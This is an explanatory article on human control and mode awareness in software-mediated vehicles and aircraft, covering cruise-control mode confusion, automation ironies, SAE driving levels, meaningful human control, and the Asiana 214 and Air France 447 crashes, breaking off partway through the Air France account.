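# Human control and situational awareness in software-mediated vehicles and aircraft

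## What it means to control a vehicle through software

In software-mediated aircraft, cars, ships and drones, a computer sits between the operator and the parts that move. It may pass a command on unchanged, soften it, block it, or issue its own commands while the operator watches. Researchers in human factors, the field of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines, ask when the operator still controls such a vehicle. Accident investigators ask the same question after a crash, and regulators have to ask it before they approve a design.

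### From a linkage to a request

In older small aircraft, steel cables connect the control column to hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. When the pilot pulls the column back, the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, moves and pitches the nose up. The pulleys and levers fix how far it moves, so unless a cable jams or snaps, the same pull always moves it by the same amount. The pilot also feels the force of the air on the elevator through the cable.

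Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with electronics. Sensors measure the position of the stick, a computer combines the measurement with airspeed and other data, and electrical signals drive the actuators that move the control surfaces. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners with the A320, which entered service in 1988. The pilot often uses the stick to request a result, such as a certain rate of roll, and the computer works out which surface movements will produce it. The computer can also do less than the pilot requests, for instance when pulling harder would stall the wings.

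Cars have adopted the same approach one component at a time, under the name drive-by-wire. In almost every new car, the accelerator pedal is a sensor, and a controller sets the motor's torque. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply many times a second while the driver keeps the pedal pressed hard. Most cars still have a steel shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels, but an electric motor can turn the steering with no hands on the wheel.

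Software control need not reduce the driver's control. Anti-lock brakes can pulse the four brakes separately, which no driver can do by foot, and they let the driver steer around an obstacle that the car would slide into with locked wheels. But the effect of an input now depends on the state of the software, so the driver has to know that state to predict what the car will do.

### A cruise control with five states

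A mode is a state of the software that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Andre and Degani (1997) begin *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* with a universal remote control whose mute button does nothing, because the user last pressed "VCR" and muting works only in "TV" mode. Nothing on the remote shows which mode it is in. Their main example is a car that Degani was driving.

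On a rainy night, a driver in slow traffic set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal to go 60, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off. He drove this way for about ten miles and forgot the cruise control was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, meaning to glide down the ramp and slow on the uphill stretch before a busy intersection. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed control of the speed. The jolt surprised him, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

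Andre and Degani describe the car and driver together as a system with five states:

| State | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed by pedal |
| 2 | On, nothing set | Controls speed by pedal |
| 3 | On, speed stored, disengaged by the brake | Controls speed by pedal |
| 4 | On, speed set, engaged | Overrides with the gas pedal |
| 5 | On, speed set, engaged and active | Idle |

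The problem arises when the driver lifts his foot off the accelerator. In state 2 the car keeps slowing. In state 4 it slows to the set speed and then enters state 5, the only transition in the system that happens without an action by the driver at that moment. The switches look the same in states 2 and 4, and this car had no light to tell them apart. Even a driver who had memorized the whole table could not tell from the controls what the car was about to do. He would have to remember what he had done ten minutes earlier, and Andre and Degani hold that a display should make this unnecessary. That standard is strict but easy to meet, since a lamp showing the set speed would be enough. One author's experience on one night doesn't show how often this happens, but the argument doesn't depend on frequency, and anyone can check it against the table.

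Degani's case was mode confusion, in which the operator believes the software is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstands what the mode does. The jolt was an automation surprise, which occurs when the software does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Mode confusion can last for miles without harm before the vehicle's behaviour exposes it and surprises the operator.

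Airline crews experience the same sequence. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and found that pilots seldom notice a misunderstanding from their displays. They notice when the aircraft fails to start descending or level off where it should, and by then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter argue that the risk is greatest when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The cruise control fits the first and last conditions exactly, but Degani's gap was in his memory more than in his understanding.

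Woods and Sarter add that pilots catch most such breakdowns in the cockpit before they have consequences. They also object to designers' usual response, which is to blame the crew and say the system "performed as designed," a description that also fits the cruise control.

### The work that automation leaves behind

For a few minutes, Degani had switched from controlling his speed by foot to supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automatic system and watching it. An airline pilot who dials in an altitude and a heading does the same for hours. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) divides ordinary driving into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the car in its lane and at its speed, over fractions of a second to seconds. The middle loop handles manoeuvres such as changing lanes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost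 covers the choice of route. Automating the innermost loop relieves the driver of the most continuous part of the work but adds the task of checking that the automation is doing it properly.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against that arrangement in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, and usually must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

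Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use, beginning with the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. A once-expert operator who has spent months watching may now be a beginner, with a harder job than the experts had because he takes over when something has already gone wrong. He also lacks a current picture of the process and, if he must act within seconds, has no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

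Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that supervisors cannot be unskilled, because they would not understand what they were seeing or know what to look for.

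In one respect the problem is worse in vehicles, because they can't always stop safely. A plant can often shut down safely, but Bainbridge notes that an aircraft in the air cannot. A car lies in between, since it can stop, but not safely everywhere. The half-hour figure transfers less neatly, because a road gives a driver plenty to look at. Still, the driver rarely sees the automation make a mistake, which is what he is there to catch. Bainbridge's proposed remedies included regular hands-on practice, simulators, and automation that fails obviously. For failures that give no warning and leave only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

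The condition she describes, in which an operator has stopped acting and so has lost track of the situation or the skill to resume control, is usually called being out of the loop. Merat and her co-authors, a working group of academics, carmakers and government researchers, add a useful middle term. They call a driver "on the loop" if he has given up physical control but still monitors the driving situation, and "out of the loop" if he has given up both. They also count a driver who steers by hand without paying attention as out of the loop, and they treat all of this as a matter of degree.

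### Situation awareness

Monitoring in this sense requires more than looking. Merat and colleagues rely on the definition of situation awareness that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1995, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting "their status in the near future". Researchers dispute how to measure situation awareness and whether the concept explains anything, but it is hard to improve on as a description of what a supervisor needs.

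A driver is following a van on a motorway using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. The van starts to indicate, and she sees hazard lights beyond it. Seeing both signals is the first level of situational awareness. The second is understanding that the van is about to change lanes because a vehicle has stopped ahead. The third is anticipating that once the van has moved over, the cruise control may detect no moving vehicle ahead and accelerate towards the stationary one. A driver who reaches only the second level understands the traffic but can still hit the stopped vehicle, because the situation she has to be aware of includes her own car's software.

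### Who has to watch: the SAE levels

The standard terms for how a driver and a car's software share this work come from the engineering body SAE International, which introduced its levels of driving automation in 2014. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but it does not drive for any sustained period. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 2, partial automation, automates both. From Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Level 4 needs no human to take over within its set conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits on where it can drive.

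The driver's duty changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles, reproduces SAE's wording. With a Level 2 feature engaged, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, and "you must constantly supervise". With a Level 3 feature engaged, you are not driving, even in the driver's seat, but "when the feature requests, you must drive". This request is called a transition demand. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, describes Level 3 as working only within limits such as certain roads, speeds or weather, with the human expected to respond appropriately when asked.

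The job of noticing trouble moves from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver has to catch silent failures, which come without warning, while at Level 3 the system has to recognise that it is reaching its limits and alert the driver in time. Bainbridge's argument applies to both levels. Level 2 depends on the sustained watching that she thought people could not do, and Level 3 depends on a takeover by someone with no current picture of the road. Merat and colleagues suspect that although Level 3 is designed to take drivers out of the loop, they may in practice need to stay on the loop to be ready for the request.

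The SAE levels classify features, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip, and the driver's duty changes with the level. An earlier SAE summary, *Automated Driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", and regulators set their own definitions of the driver's role.

### Responsibility, authority, ability

A level can easily assign a duty to someone who cannot carry it out, so responsibility, authority and ability need to be distinguished. Responsibility is the duty to see that something is done and to answer for it afterwards. Authority covers what the human or the software is able and permitted to command, and whose command prevails when they conflict. Ability is having the skill, information and time to do the task well. A sound design makes nobody answer for more than they can command, and gives nobody authority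 over more than they can handle. On the exit ramp, Degani was fully responsible, and he had authority because touching the brake would have disengaged the cruise control. But he lacked the ability for the second or two that mattered, because he did not know the cruise control was on.

An operator has effective control when four conditions hold together:

- Knowledge: the operator knows what the vehicle and its software are doing.
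- Means: there is a control within reach that can change it.
- Time: enough of it remains to understand, decide and act before the harm is done.
- Precedence: when the operator acts, the operator's command prevails over the software's.

Degani had the means and the precedence, but he lacked the knowledge. That also used up his time, because he couldn't respond to the problem until he noticed it. Other combinations of these conditions can fail too. A pilot may understand exactly what the software is doing while it keeps overriding him, or a driver may have a working brake but only half a second to use it.

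### Meaningful human control

All four conditions concern one person at one moment. The broader idea of "meaningful human control" came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments asked for such control over the use of force without defining it precisely. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says its purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and also apply it to automated cars. They begin by arguing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

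They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond reliably to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed to match. As an example of failure, they describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right as long as the wolves stood in snow. A steering system that follows painted lines has the same weakness where the lines don't match the lane.

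The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because they decided to drink. With a software-controlled car, responsibility might trace back to an engineer or to a manager who approved a software release.

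Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Nearly the same description fits a carmaker and a Level 2 driver. The remedies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose include training and licensing drivers, studying whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part, and changing the road, since separate lanes would spare automated cars the encounters with cyclists that they cannot handle.

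The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. They can be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's, and for automated cars the account gives the traffic rules priority over an individual driver's interpretation of them. A car that kept to the speed limit when its driver pressed the accelerator to go faster could therefore satisfy the tracking condition while overriding the driver.

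## Asiana Flight 214: an autothrottle mode that had stopped holding speed

Degani had forgotten his cruise control was on when it took over the car's speed. The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 made the opposite mistake, thinking their Boeing 777's autothrottle was working. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed, but it had stopped moving them. On July 6, 2013, the aircraft, arriving from Seoul in clear weather, came in low and slow and struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Of the 307 people aboard, three died and 49 were seriously injured.

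The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, reproduces most of the NTSB's reconstruction from the flight recorders.

### Too high and short of time

A trainee captain was flying from the left seat. He had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 in the 777 (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The instructor beside him was in command and supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer watched from the seat behind. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides the descent, was out of service, so the crew had to judge their height by eye. The NTSB's public meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, record that the trainee had never done this in a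 777 outside a simulator and felt stressed about it.

The 777 can hold a speed in two ways. In speed mode (displayed as SPD), the autothrottle holds the speed by moving the thrust levers. In flight level change mode (FLCH), the aircraft raises its nose to slow down and lowers it to speed up, while the autothrottle supplies the thrust to climb or descend to the altitude the pilot has set.

About 14 nautical miles out, a controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots (207 miles per hour) and keep that speed until five miles from the airport. The trainee set the lower speed with the autopilot in flight level change (FLCH) mode. The autopilot raised the nose to slow down, which cut the descent rate from about 900 feet per minute to about 300. He then switched to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent and set 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow to regain the proper path. Five miles out,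 the aircraft was still 400 feet too high and flying at 174 knots. When test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started from that point in a simulator, they could not stabilize the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana's rules allowed.

### Seven seconds of mode changes

The trainee needed to lose height quickly, and FLCH would normally do that by cutting the thrust to idle. But FLCH steers towards the target altitude, which he had just set to 3,000 feet, ready for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet when he selected FLCH, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose came up for a climb. NTSB investigator William Bramble, quoted in Rosenkrans (2015), *Lasting Impact*, thought the trainee had apparently forgotten setting the altitude less than a minute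 earlier.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers back made the autothrottle change to HOLD, a mode in which it cuts power to the motors that move the levers. With the autopilot off as well, no automatic system was controlling the speed.

| Time | Event | Autothrottle display | Height (ft) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
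| 11:26:26 | Trainee selects FLCH | SPD changes to THR (thrust) | 1,550 | 172 |
| 11:26:29 | Autopilot off | THR | 1,500 | 169 |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle | THR changes to HOLD | about 1,400 | about 167 |
| 11:26:38 | Trainee sets a target of 137 knots | HOLD | 1,300 | 165 |
| 11:26:55 | Descent rate reaches 1,500 ft per minute | HOLD | 1,000 | 151 |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes the 500-foot check | HOLD | 500 | 137 |
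| 11:27:24 | Speed is below the 132-knot landing reference | HOLD | 331 | 130 |
| 11:27:31 | All four runway guidance lights are red | HOLD | 219 | 122 |
| 11:27:39 | Low-speed alert sounds | HOLD | 124 | 114 |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, then THR | about 90 | 110 |
| 11:27:47 | Speed reaches its minimum | THR | 39 | 103 |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | THR | | 106 |

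The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the modes as abbreviations. When HOLD replaced THR, a green box surrounded the word for ten seconds. None of the three pilots noticed the change. The trainee had not called out his selection of FLCH, as Asiana's procedures required, and the instructor was busy with the flap lever at that moment. Half a second before HOLD appeared, the instructor said "flight director", referring to another part of the same system, and a second after it appeared, the trainee answered "check".

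For the next forty seconds the falling speed looked normal, because the aircraft had been too fast. At 500 feet it was at its target speed of 137 knots and slightly high. But the engine fans were turning at 24 percent of their rated speed, and a steady approach needed about 56 percent. The aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The approach was unstable, and Asiana's rules called for a go-around. The NTSB noted that crews continue to a landing in about 97 percent of unstable approaches.

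As the aircraft sank below the correct path, the guidance lights beside the runway turned from white to red. The trainee told investigators he feared he would fail the flight if all four went red, so he raised the nose. With the engines at idle, this slowed the aircraft further. Eleven seconds before impact, an alert sounded from a system designed to warn of a stall in cruise. Tests showed that a go-around begun then would probably have cleared the ground. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about four seconds after the alert.

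### Why the speed protection did not act

The 777 had an automatic protection against flying too slowly, which pilots call autothrottle wakeup. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's operations work on the case, explains it in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. If the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and restores the selected speed. With landing flaps set, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. According to the recorded speeds, the aircraft slowed past 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, nine or ten seconds before the alert. Adding thrust then would probably have prevented the crash.

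Wakeup does not work in HOLD because it could push the thrust levers forward after the pilot had set them by hand. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust manually for a moment had to switch the autothrottle off. Boeing designed HOLD so that the pilot could move the levers and the autothrottle would leave them there.

HOLD ends when the aircraft reaches the target altitude, or when the pilot selects another mode, turns off the autothrottle's arming switches or pushes the thrust past its limit. It also ends if the autopilot is off and both pilots switch off their flight directors, the guidance bars on their displays. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The trainee, who was flying, and the instructor, who was monitoring, both remembered doing so, but the recorder shows that only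 the trainee's went off. If both had been off at the same time, even briefly, the autothrottle would have returned to SPD and held 137 knots. According to the NTSB slides, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

The trainee met three of the four conditions of effective control. He had the means, since the levers were beside him, and precedence, since his manual input had overridden the software. He also had time, as 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the levers moving forward. He lacked knowledge, because he did not know that he now had to hold the speed himself. He thought the autothrottle would resume after he briefly overrode it by pulling the levers, but the software left them at idle for 70 seconds.

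### A misunderstanding that others shared

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle (A/T) would maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He thought it did not matter whether he had pressed the FLCH button, because he was flying by hand and, in the NTSB's paraphrase, "the A/T was always working". He had been an Airbus A320 captain since 2007, and he also expected the autothrottle to apply full thrust at minimum speed, as a protection on the A320 does.

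Other people who knew the aircraft held similar beliefs. One Asiana instructor predicted that the levers would move forward again once the pilot released them. Another did not know which mode would result, and two others answered correctly. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's crews in 777 simulators since 2006 said he first learned of the exception from a 2012 change to Boeing's manual. A ground instructor had encountered it three times in flight and warned his students, apparently including the trainee, but called it an "anomaly". NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt objected in a separate statement that the system was working as its designers intended. According to FlightGlobal, Sumwalt had also asked the head of training at a large 777 operator whether crews knew about the exception, and was told it wasn't "widely known at all".

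In 2010, three years before the crash, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was flying the new 787, which uses essentially the same logic, and was alarmed when the autothrottle did not hold the speed. Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change* reports that in 2011 the FAA "strongly encouraged" Boeing to make wakeup available in every mode on the 787. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Sumwalt said that "nothing was done" for the 777. This seems to conflict with the simulator instructor's memory of a 2012 update, though any update evidently had not reached this crew.

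### The crew, the design and Boeing's objection

In the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, all four elements of the probable cause concern the crew: they mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they started the go-around too late. The design is included in the first contributing factor, the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which were "inadequately described" in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The other contributing factors are the crew's poor communication about the automation, the trainee's inadequate preparation for visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and crew fatigue.

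Boeing told the NTSB that the aircraft had worked as it should until the crash and "did not contribute to the accident" (Claims Journal, 2014). It argued that "numerous cues", some visible and some that the pilots could feel, should have alerted the crew to the falling speed and the wrong thrust, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2014). When the NTSB published its findings, Boeing immediately rejected the idea that the automation had contributed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, while Asiana agreed with the finding on complexity.

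Boeing's point about the cues is serious. The airspeed was on the display in front of each pilot, and on a Boeing the thrust levers move with the autothrottle, so a pilot resting a hand on them would have felt that they were fully back. None of the three pilots could later say where the levers had been. Cox himself finds it hard to understand why nobody acted, and he says the plane would have landed if the crew had pushed the thrust to its normal setting at 500 feet.

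Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24, and explained that the crew paid less attention to airspeed because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. The trainee also had not adjusted the trim, which relieves the force on the control column, after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force, so he hardly felt the few extra pounds that falling speed added. The mistaken belief about HOLD therefore helps explain the poor monitoring that Boeing blamed, which makes the NTSB's division of the causes more convincing than Boeing's. Even the NTSB's division may understate the part the design played.

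### Strasbourg and "kill the capture"

Pilots had made errors of this kind for at least two decades. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The autopilot could descend either at a chosen vertical speed or at a chosen angle, and pilots set both through the same window. The crew probably meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but they were in vertical speed mode, where "3.3" meant 3,300 feet per minute. They couldn't see the ground at night in bad weather, and a late path correction from the controller had probably added to their workload. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds as four digits.

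The second case, known as "kill the capture", comes from a simulator study of an MD-88 airliner that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer described in 1995. The captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed altitude capture, which would level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot switched by itself from climbing to capturing. A fraction of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. Earlier in the climb, this would have left the capture armed, but now it cancelled the capture, and the aircraft climbed about 500 feet too high before he stopped it.

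In both cases, as at San Francisco, the software worked as designed, and the result of an action depended on a mode that the pilot had misjudged. The display gave some indication of the mode each time. At Strasbourg it was a label and a decimal point, and on the MD-88 it was a change in the annunciator just as the captain was reaching for a dial.

### How well pilots watch the modes

Lacagnina quotes the NTSB as calling it "not surprising" that three pilots missed the word HOLD, because research had shown that pilots often fail to notice mode changes on the annunciator, especially unexpected ones.

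Nadine Sarter and David Woods published some of that research in 1994, in an experiment with airline pilots on a simulated 737 flight. They built the scenario around events that tested how well the pilots understood the flight computer and whether they could keep track of what it was doing. The pilots could operate the computer in standard situations, but unusual and urgent ones exposed gaps in their knowledge.

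In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew an hour-long scenario in a full simulator, with events designed to make the automation hard to follow. The pilots looked at basic flight data such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They frequently did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or did not notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Some looked at the new mode and still didn't work out what it meant for the flight. With twenty pilots and a deliberately difficult scenario, the study can't show how often these lapses happen in ordinary flying. It does suggest that a green box is an unreliable way to alert a busy pilot that he must now control the speed, and that even a pilot who sees it may not understand it. Given what he believed, the Asiana trainee might have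 read HOLD and carried on as before.

### Searching for the mismatch before the flight

If mode confusion is a mismatch between how the machine works and how the pilot thinks it works, engineers can look for it by comparing models of the two. They describe the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another, and describe the pilot's mental model in the same way. Then they run both models through the same events and look for a point where they diverge.

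The MD-88 case can be worked through by hand using three events. In *near*, the aircraft comes close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. In *adjust*, the pilot changes the climb rate, and in *reach*, the aircraft arrives at 5,000 feet. The autopilot starts as armed, *near* moves it to capturing, and *reach* then moves it to level. An *adjust* leaves an armed autopilot armed, but it moves a capturing autopilot to a fourth state, unarmed, in which the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet. The pilot's model has only two states, armed until the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet and level after that.

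| Events | Machine | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| near, reach | armed, capturing, level | armed, armed, level |
| adjust, near, reach | armed, armed, capturing, level | armed, armed, armed, level |
| near, adjust, reach | armed, capturing, unarmed, unarmed | armed, armed, armed, level |

A pilot could fly the first two sequences for years and find his model correct each time. In the third, the machine drops the capture at *adjust*, but he can't tell from the aircraft's behaviour until *reach*, when it fails to level off. Bredereke and Lankenau give an abstract example of the same delay, in which the two models diverge at the second input and the user is surprised at the fourth.

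A computer does this by following every event from every reachable pair of states. This example has only five pairs, and the search soon finds the one in which the machine is still climbing but the pilot believes it is level. Real autopilots have far too many combinations to check by hand. Computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues coded the machine and the mental model as one set of rules and had a program look for violations of stated conditions. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann modelled the two separately and searched their combination for problem states. They also proposed a way to check whether the display gives users all the information they need, and a way to generate the interface and the manual from the model.

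Bredereke and Lankenau turn "the user must not be surprised" into an exact condition. Let P be the machine and S the mental model. A *trace* is a sequence of events that can happen, and a *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that may be refused after it. The machine conforms to the mental model if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

The first part of the definition rules out behaviour that the user thinks is impossible. The second rules out the machine not doing something that the user thinks it must do. After *near, adjust, reach*, the MD-88 does not level off, which the captain's model does not allow for, so the check fails. If the user knows that he doesn't know which of two things will happen, either one conforms to his model. Bredereke and Lankenau also model the user's senses, because a person can compare the machine with his expectations only through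 what he perceives.

The weak point is S. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that extracting a mental model from a real person is difficult and expensive, and that the model changes as the person learns and forgets. People also have only part of what they know in mind during a task. They argue that a model taken from training material is still useful, because any confusion it leads to could affect many users. Rushby goes further and argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately".

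Asiana 214 gives some support to each side. A checker given the trainee's stated belief that the autothrottle always resumes after an override should find HOLD at once, and interviews with a few 777 instructors would have supplied that belief years earlier. But the method would not have predicted that he would forget the 3,000 feet he had just set, a setting he understood perfectly well. It also cannot estimate how likely a bad sequence is, or whether tired people will look at an airspeed display in time. Hourizi and Johnson, critics whom Bredereke and Lankenau cite, make the related objection that users tend to notice evidence that confirms the mode they already have in mind.

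### Training first, alerts later

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require better 777 training on the autothrottle's modes, including a demonstration of when it does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, which would produce guidance on making such systems more intuitive, and for design requirements for a "low energy" alert suited to the approach. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports that the NTSB also wanted Boeing to work on a design that would keep the combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum throughout the flight.

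Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus and said it had carried out the training recommendations. The NTSB had also told the airline to let pilots fly by hand more often, because its policy had been to use as much automation as possible. The FAA had already encouraged airlines in 2013 to have their pilots fly manually more often, and had added manual manoeuvres to required training. Its 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management treats hand flying, automation and monitoring as parts of one task.

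The alert took longer, and in January 2018 the FAA assigned it to an advisory group with members from industry, the pilots' union, NASA and regulators. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) proposed, without dissent, requiring new airliners to give "a timely low energy alert" in any normal landing configuration. The alert would have to work in both manual and automatic flight and come early enough for a crew to respond without exceptional skill or alertness. Designers could combine it with automatic thrust. Two parts of the proposal directly address what happened on Flight 214. The alert would take height and thrust into account as well as speed, and evaluators would have to consider conditions in which automatic protection "may not be available". The proposal covers only new designs and significant changes to old ones, so it would not apply to 777s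 already flying.

Regulators remained concerned about mode awareness. The FAA's *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022), an information bulletin, warned operators of the 777 and 787 that the autopilot flight director system could be latched in altitude hold on takeoff and that crews might mismanage the mode display. The FAA did not consider this unsafe enough to order a change. In November 2022, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, issued a regional safety advisory recommending a routine called CAMI: confirm an input with the other pilot, activate it, monitor the result and intervene if necessary. If the trainee had followed it, he would have said "flight level change" aloud, and the instructor might have noticed the 3,000-foot altitude setting. But the monitoring step still relies on pilots reading the mode display, which the eye-tracking study found they often neglect.

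## Air France Flight 447: control handed back to a surprised crew

The Asiana crew never noticed that the software had stopped controlling their speed. On Air France Flight 447, an alarm sounded as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but no display explained why. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of June 1, 2009. Less than four and a half minutes after the alarm, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, uses their data to reconstruct what happened.

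### From cruise to stall

At about 2:02 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying. The captain had implicitly made him the relief commander, although he had 2,936 flight hours and his colleague on the left had 6,547. They were at 35,000 feet, near the top of a cloud layer in a belt of storms. The pilot flying had wanted to climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

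The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected in them faster than the heaters could melt the ice, so the measured speed fell sharply while the real speed hardly changed. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three readings. They discard a reading that differs too much from the other two, and if the remaining two then disagree, they discard those as well. The computers also switch to a set of control rules with fewer protections if the measured speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

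At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the rules governing the flight controls changed. The autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle, disconnected a few seconds later. The copilot on the right said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he countered with large side-to-side control movements. He also pulled the nose up, possibly because the displayed altitude had just fallen by about 300 feet. The altimeter's correction depends on the measured speed, so the blocked probes had corrupted the altitude reading too.

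The rest of the flight depends on two angles: pitch, the angle of the nose to the horizon, and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. When the angle of attack grows too large, the airflow separates from the wings and they stall, losing much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Altitude (ft) | Pitch | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
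| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects | 35,000 | | |
| 2:10:16 | Left copilot: "we've lost the speeds" | climbing | rising to 11° | |
| 2:10:36 | Left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | about 37,000 | | |
| 2:10:49 | Nose has come down after the left copilot's warnings | still climbing | just over 6° | just under 5° |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins; pilot applies full thrust and pulls back | 37,500 | 7° | about 6° |
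| about 2:11:10 | Aircraft reaches its highest point | 38,000 | 16° | 16° |
| 2:11:42 | Captain returns; the stall warning stops soon after | 35,000 | up to 15° | over 40° |
| about 2:12 | Both copilots report having no valid displays | 31,500 | | about 40° |
| 2:13:32 | Right copilot calls out the altitude | about 10,000 | | over 35° |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ends | sea level | 16° | |

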